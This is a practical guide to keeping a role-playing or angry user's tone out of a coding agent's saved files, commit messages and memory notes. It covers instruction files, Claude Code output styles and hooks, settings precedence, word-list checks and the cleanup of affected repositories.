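When the role-playing user tells the agent to "talk like one," the agent has to guess where the pirate speech should stop. The easiest way to prevent this is to set the limit in the same message: "Talk like a pirate in chat. Write everything you save in the project's usual style." The second sentence is needed because "in chat only" rules out pirate speech in files without specifying which style to use instead.

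A user who wants the voice every day can put it in a personal instruction file. For the online shop, it might look like this:

```
Voice for the payment-retry project
- In chat, talk like a ship's first mate.
- In code, comments, error messages, commit messages, pull requests,
  documentation and saved notes, use the project's plain style.
- If I ask for another style in one file, use it only there.
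```

The list is long because an agent might not treat a pull request description as a file. The last line allows for requests like the sea-shanty changelog.

Some published voices are already limited to chat. Awesome Copilot's *Caveman Mode*, a set of instructions for very short replies, makes the chat terse but keeps code output standard. A developer writing for the web company Spatie found that a caveman voice made reviewing an agent's work funnier, so limiting the voice to chat loses little of the fun. The developer still wanted normal explanations for changes that involved trade-offs.

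### Banning words and banning actions

Adding an instruction like "never write 'fuck' in a comment" may not keep the word out, and could make it more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this kind of ban on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer and an instruction not to use it. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when its probability without the ban was under 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. In 27% of the failures, the ban had made the word more probable.

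Swear words are normally improbable in code comments, so a ban on them would mostly work but prevent little. The ban could weaken as a coding session puts more text between the instruction and the comment. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that forbidden concepts came back more strongly after longer distracting text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) is more reassuring, because it found that concepts a model had been told to suppress were still detectable in its internal activity, but generally less so than concepts mentioned without a ban. Naming a swear word in a ban probably does little extra harm, because the hostile user has already used it in the conversation.

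A bigger weakness of bans is that they cover only what they name. "Properly fix retries, now fully verified" can still leak the user's tone without using a forbidden word. Similarly, OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins did not remove the habit the model had learned in training.

Bans on actions have better support. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a file of 18 rules, had it fix real bugs, and removed one rule at a time. The success rate fell by more than five percentage points when they removed any of three rules, all prohibitions: don't refactor unrelated code, don't modify unrelated files and don't install new dependencies. It rose by more than five points when they removed any of four others, all positive instructions, including one to follow the existing code style.

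This is only weak evidence against the shop's rule. Each comparison used 35 tasks. Only the refactoring rule had a significant effect, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the code passed its tests, and a rule could slightly lower the pass rate while still improving the comments. A reasonable compromise is to name the plain style in one line and add a prohibition such as "Do not reword comments unless your change makes them wrong", which also protects old jokes in the comments.

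Better test results don't show that a tone rule is working, either. In the same study, randomly chosen rule files raised the success rate from 50.0% to 63.8%, exactly as much as carefully written ones.

### What Claude Code's output styles change

Claude Code sends an output style's instructions with every request, so the user doesn't have to repeat them. According to Anthropic, a custom style also removes a section of the full system prompt, the one on how to limit changes, write comments and check work. That makes sense for someone who is turning Claude into a data analyst, but the pirate still has to fix payments. Setting `keep-coding-instructions` to true keeps the section:

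```
---
name: First mate
keep-coding-instructions: true
---
In chat, talk like a ship's first mate.
Write everything you save in the project's plain style.
```

The setting restores the general advice on comments but doesn't confine the pirate voice to chat, so the last line is still necessary. Claude Code ignores misspelled fields, so someone who types `keep_coding_instructions` loses the section without warning. The setting also has no effect with Claude Code's shorter system prompt, because that prompt doesn't contain the section. Users who want to rely on the setting can select the full prompt by setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SIMPLE_SYSTEM_PROMPT` to 0.

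Most subagents, the helpers that Claude starts for part of a task, don't receive the output style. A subagent that writes the README therefore won't get the pirate voice or the line about plain files from it. That line should also be in the project's instruction file, although some subagents start without that file too.

Among the built-in styles, Explanatory puts its explanations in the conversation rather than in code comments. Learning leaves `TODO(human)` comments in the code for the user to complete, so its users should search for any that remain before committing.

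Codex lets users choose a Friendly personality, a Pragmatic one or none. OpenAI says that editing the custom instructions in the same settings updates the user's personal AGENTS.md. An instruction there to write like a pirate would apply to every project.

### Personal, project and organisation settings

Products resolve conflicts between these levels differently:

| Product | What happens when levels conflict |
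|---|---|
| Claude Code, settings | The organisation's value wins, then the command line, the user's settings for this project, the shared project settings and the user's general settings |
| Claude Code, instruction files | All of them load, and Claude may follow either of two conflicting rules |
| Copilot on GitHub's website | Personal instructions come first, then the repository's, then the organisation's |
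| Copilot's command-line tool | It combines the files, with no general order |
| Codex, configuration | Project values override personal ones if the user trusts the project |

If the shop commits Claude Code's Default style to its shared settings, the role-playing user can still select First mate in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which Anthropic ranks above the shared file, without changing colleagues' sessions. This ranking only determines which style is active. If the user has a personal rule to write pirate comments and the project has a rule to write plain ones, both rules end up in the context, and the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict.

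On GitHub's website, Copilot gives personal instructions priority over project instructions, which is awkward for shared files. The personal instructions apply only to chat there, which limits the damage unless someone pastes a reply into a file. For Copilot's command-line tool, GitHub just advises users to avoid conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Config basics* describes project overrides for Codex, which could hold a team's settings but not its members' personal preferences.

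Instructions about an agent's voice belong in each user's personal settings, with the style of shared files set at the project level. An organisation can set a plain default, but making one voice compulsory is a poor idea. GitHub warns that an instruction to answer "in the style of a friendly colleague" may not work as intended in a large, varied repository.

### Have the published rule sets been tested?

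*agent-style* is a package of 21 writing rules that an agent loads before it drafts anything. Twelve come from writing guides such as Strunk and White's, and nine from habits that its makers observed in AI text. The rules cover needless words, overused transitions, casual dashes and similar faults. According to *anywhere-agents*, a larger configuration package that includes it, *agent-style* bans about 45 words typical of AI and some formatting.

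The package's makers tested it on five pull request descriptions, three sections of design documents and two commit messages. Each model wrote every text twice with the rules and twice without. With the rules, the average number of violations per text fell from 3.1 to about 1.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 1.3 to 1.0 for GPT-5.4. The makers say the results are not statistically significant. The test counted violations of the package's own rules and compared prompts with and without the rules, so it doesn't show how well they would work with an angry user.

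*My agent.md to improve LLM-assisted code quality* (Sanglard, 2026) lists a developer's personal rules, which include using as few words as possible in comments and commit messages, avoiding praise, and writing comments that explain what a block does and why. Sanglard reports that the code improved considerably, but he gives no controlled comparison. His rules for commit messages include a capital letter, no final full stop, an imperative verb and at most 50 characters. The message "Fix my stupid mistake, sorry" follows all four. It conflicts only with his more general rules to cut needless words and to explain the reason for a change.

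Sanglard also finds that the agent follows his rules less closely as a session gets longer, so he starts a new session for each feature or tells the agent to reload the file. In *ContextEcho*, a short reminder restored the assistant's manner, but the researchers measured this in chat.

Every rule also takes up context. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md because Claude follows longer files less reliably. KDnuggets' *10 Rules for Getting Better Results from AI Coding Agents* cites research on 100 popular repositories in which 62% of the instruction files had "lint leakage", meaning rules better left to an automatic checker. But instruction files don't necessarily slow an agent down. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a study of 124 pull-request tasks in which the median run took 28.64% less time with an AGENTS.md.

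The open-source project verl-omni has a sensible policy for deciding when to add a rule. Its *Editing Agent Instructions* tells contributors to try a prompt without the rule first, and to handle a one-off incident with an automatic check instead of another sentence in the file. Under this policy, a single rude comment would call for a check, not a new rule.

### Checking text before it is saved

The simplest check is to read the diff before committing, looking only at the words. This takes seconds for a three-line payment fix. However, people skim long diffs, and the diff doesn't include the commit message, the pull request description or any notes stored outside the repository.

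A word list catches the crudest leakage. This command searches only the lines that a commit would add:

```
git diff --cached -U0 | grep '^+[^+]' |
  grep -iwE 'fuck|fucking|scurvy|as you requested'
```

A team can run the check from Git's pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it creates a commit. Checking the commit message requires a separate `commit-msg` hook, because the message doesn't exist yet when the pre-commit hook runs. Developers can skip both hooks, and cloning a repository doesn't install them, so a shared project should repeat the check on its server.

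The list should be short, since a word like "damn" will mostly match labelled quotations. The tests for a profanity filter need an exemption. Moving an old comment can still raise a false alarm, because Git treats the moved line as new. Keeping the words in a script also keeps them out of the agent's context, which avoids Rana's problem.

Claude Code can run a check even earlier. Anthropic describes hooks that inspect an edit before it happens. If a hook's script exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the edit and passes on the reason, and Claude can try again. A useful reason would be "Reword this comment in the project's plain style and keep the technical content". A hook on the editing tools misses text that Claude writes through shell commands, including commit messages and some files. Another hook can scan the project's files at the end of each turn.

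A judge model can catch leaked tone that a word list can't, such as "The key really is created only once now". Claude Code's prompt hooks send each proposed edit to a model, which allows or rejects it. By default a rejection ends the turn, but the `continueOnBlock` setting sends the reason back to Claude so it can continue. The judge works only from the hook's input, which may not show that the file belongs to a comic game, so it could reject a goose character's line, "Honk!" Agent hooks can read other files, but they take longer and are still experimental.

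False alarms add up when a judge reads every edit. If it wrongly rejects 2% of clean edits, an agent that makes 50 edits a day has to redo about one clean edit each day. Judging the finished pull request once takes less work, and a person can overrule the result.

### Memory entries without the quarrel

A memory entry should state a fact, a decision or a preference, and where it applies, without the user's mood.

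The same approach works for comments and commit messages:

| Artifact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | "Do NOT touch this again, it finally works" | "Keep this above the loop: a new key on each attempt charges the customer again." |
| Comment | "Belay that second charge, ye scurvy loop" | "The provider ignores a repeated charge if the key is the same." |
| Commit message | "Properly fix retries, now fully verified" | "Reuse idempotency key across payment retries", with the tests that ran listed below it |
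| Commit message | "Give accounting its weekend back" | "Stop double charges when the provider times out" |
| Memory | "Explodes if replies are long" | "Prefers progress reports of one or two sentences in chat." |
| Memory | "Captain wants pirate talk" | "Pirate speech in chat; plain style in files." |

The first comment contains a real warning, and somebody has to find out what the warning is before rewording the comment. "Fully verified" should become a list of tests only if the agent ran them, and the memory file should record a preference for short reports only if the user has one.

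Claude Code displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it stores something. The user can then open the notes with `/memory` and edit them as ordinary text. Few people will do this after every session, so the best time to look is just after an argument. Turning memory off prevents all leakage through the notes, but also loses useful corrections, such as the one about running the retry tests.

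### Repairing files that already have the problem

The user should correct stored instructions first, because the agent doing the cleanup will load any bad line still in them. Anthropic's `/doctor prompt-audit` command looks for outdated or conflicting instructions and proposes edits. It doesn't check tone, and by default it doesn't cover Claude's own memory notes, so someone has to read those separately. After correcting the instructions and notes, the user should start a new session, because the old one still has the bad line in its context.

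1. **Find the affected text.** `git grep` searches the current files and `git log --grep` searches commit messages. Neither will find an apology or an invented joke that nobody thought to search for, so it helps to identify the commits from the bad session and read everything they added.

2. **Reword it without losing the content.** Write down what each line tells a maintainer, then replace the line. The rewording should have its own commit, separate from any bug fix, so that a reviewer can see that nothing else changed. If an agent does the work, it should get a list of the lines and an instruction to leave the rest alone.

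3. **Rename identifiers last.** An editor's rename command updates references in the code but can miss a name that appears as text in a configuration file or database. For a public function, the old name can stay as a wrapper that warns its callers:

```python
import warnings

def fix_daves_garbage(rows):
    warnings.warn("Use normalize_invoice_dates instead",
                  DeprecationWarning, stacklevel=2)
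    return normalize_invoice_dates(rows)
```

4. **Run the tests again.** Changing a comment shouldn't affect a program, but tests sometimes compare exact error messages, and Python can run examples in docstrings as tests. Operators should also check that no alert depends on an old log string.

5. **Decide what to do about the history.** `git commit --amend` can reword the latest message before anyone else has copied it. Published messages are usually best left alone. Rewriting them also invalidates any cryptographic signatures on the commits, and "Properly fix retries" isn't worth that. A message that abuses a named person or reveals a customer's details may be. Even then, anyone who has leaked a password must change it, since old copies of the history may survive. For a message that is merely confusing, `git notes` can attach a correction without altering the commit, although hosting sites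 often don't display it.

### Which controls suit which project

On a solo project, a one-sentence instruction limiting the agent's use of the voice and a look at the diff are normally enough. A blocking hook would mostly interrupt the owner, who may enjoy the jokes. If the project becomes public, its owner should read the files and commit messages before publishing, while the commit history is still easy to rewrite.

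A shared repository needs a written style for its files, since new contributors can't guess it. Personal voices can stay in local settings. A narrow word check on the server and human review will catch most of the leakage that matters, and a judge model is worth adding only where customers read the text or reviewers can't keep up. The team should also review changes to its instruction files as carefully as changes to code. GitHub says Copilot reads the instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request that adds a rule to write like a pirate could change the tone of its own review.

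Model developers could address the habit itself by training on examples in which the user is furious or playing a part and the saved files are still plain. They would need to mix in examples in which the user really does want a funny file, or the model might learn to make every file plain. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries this for leakage. A developer could run the leakage test, including the tasks that need style, before and after the training. Developers also choose the defaults that most users never change, such as what a memory note records and whether a custom voice removes the advice on writing comments.
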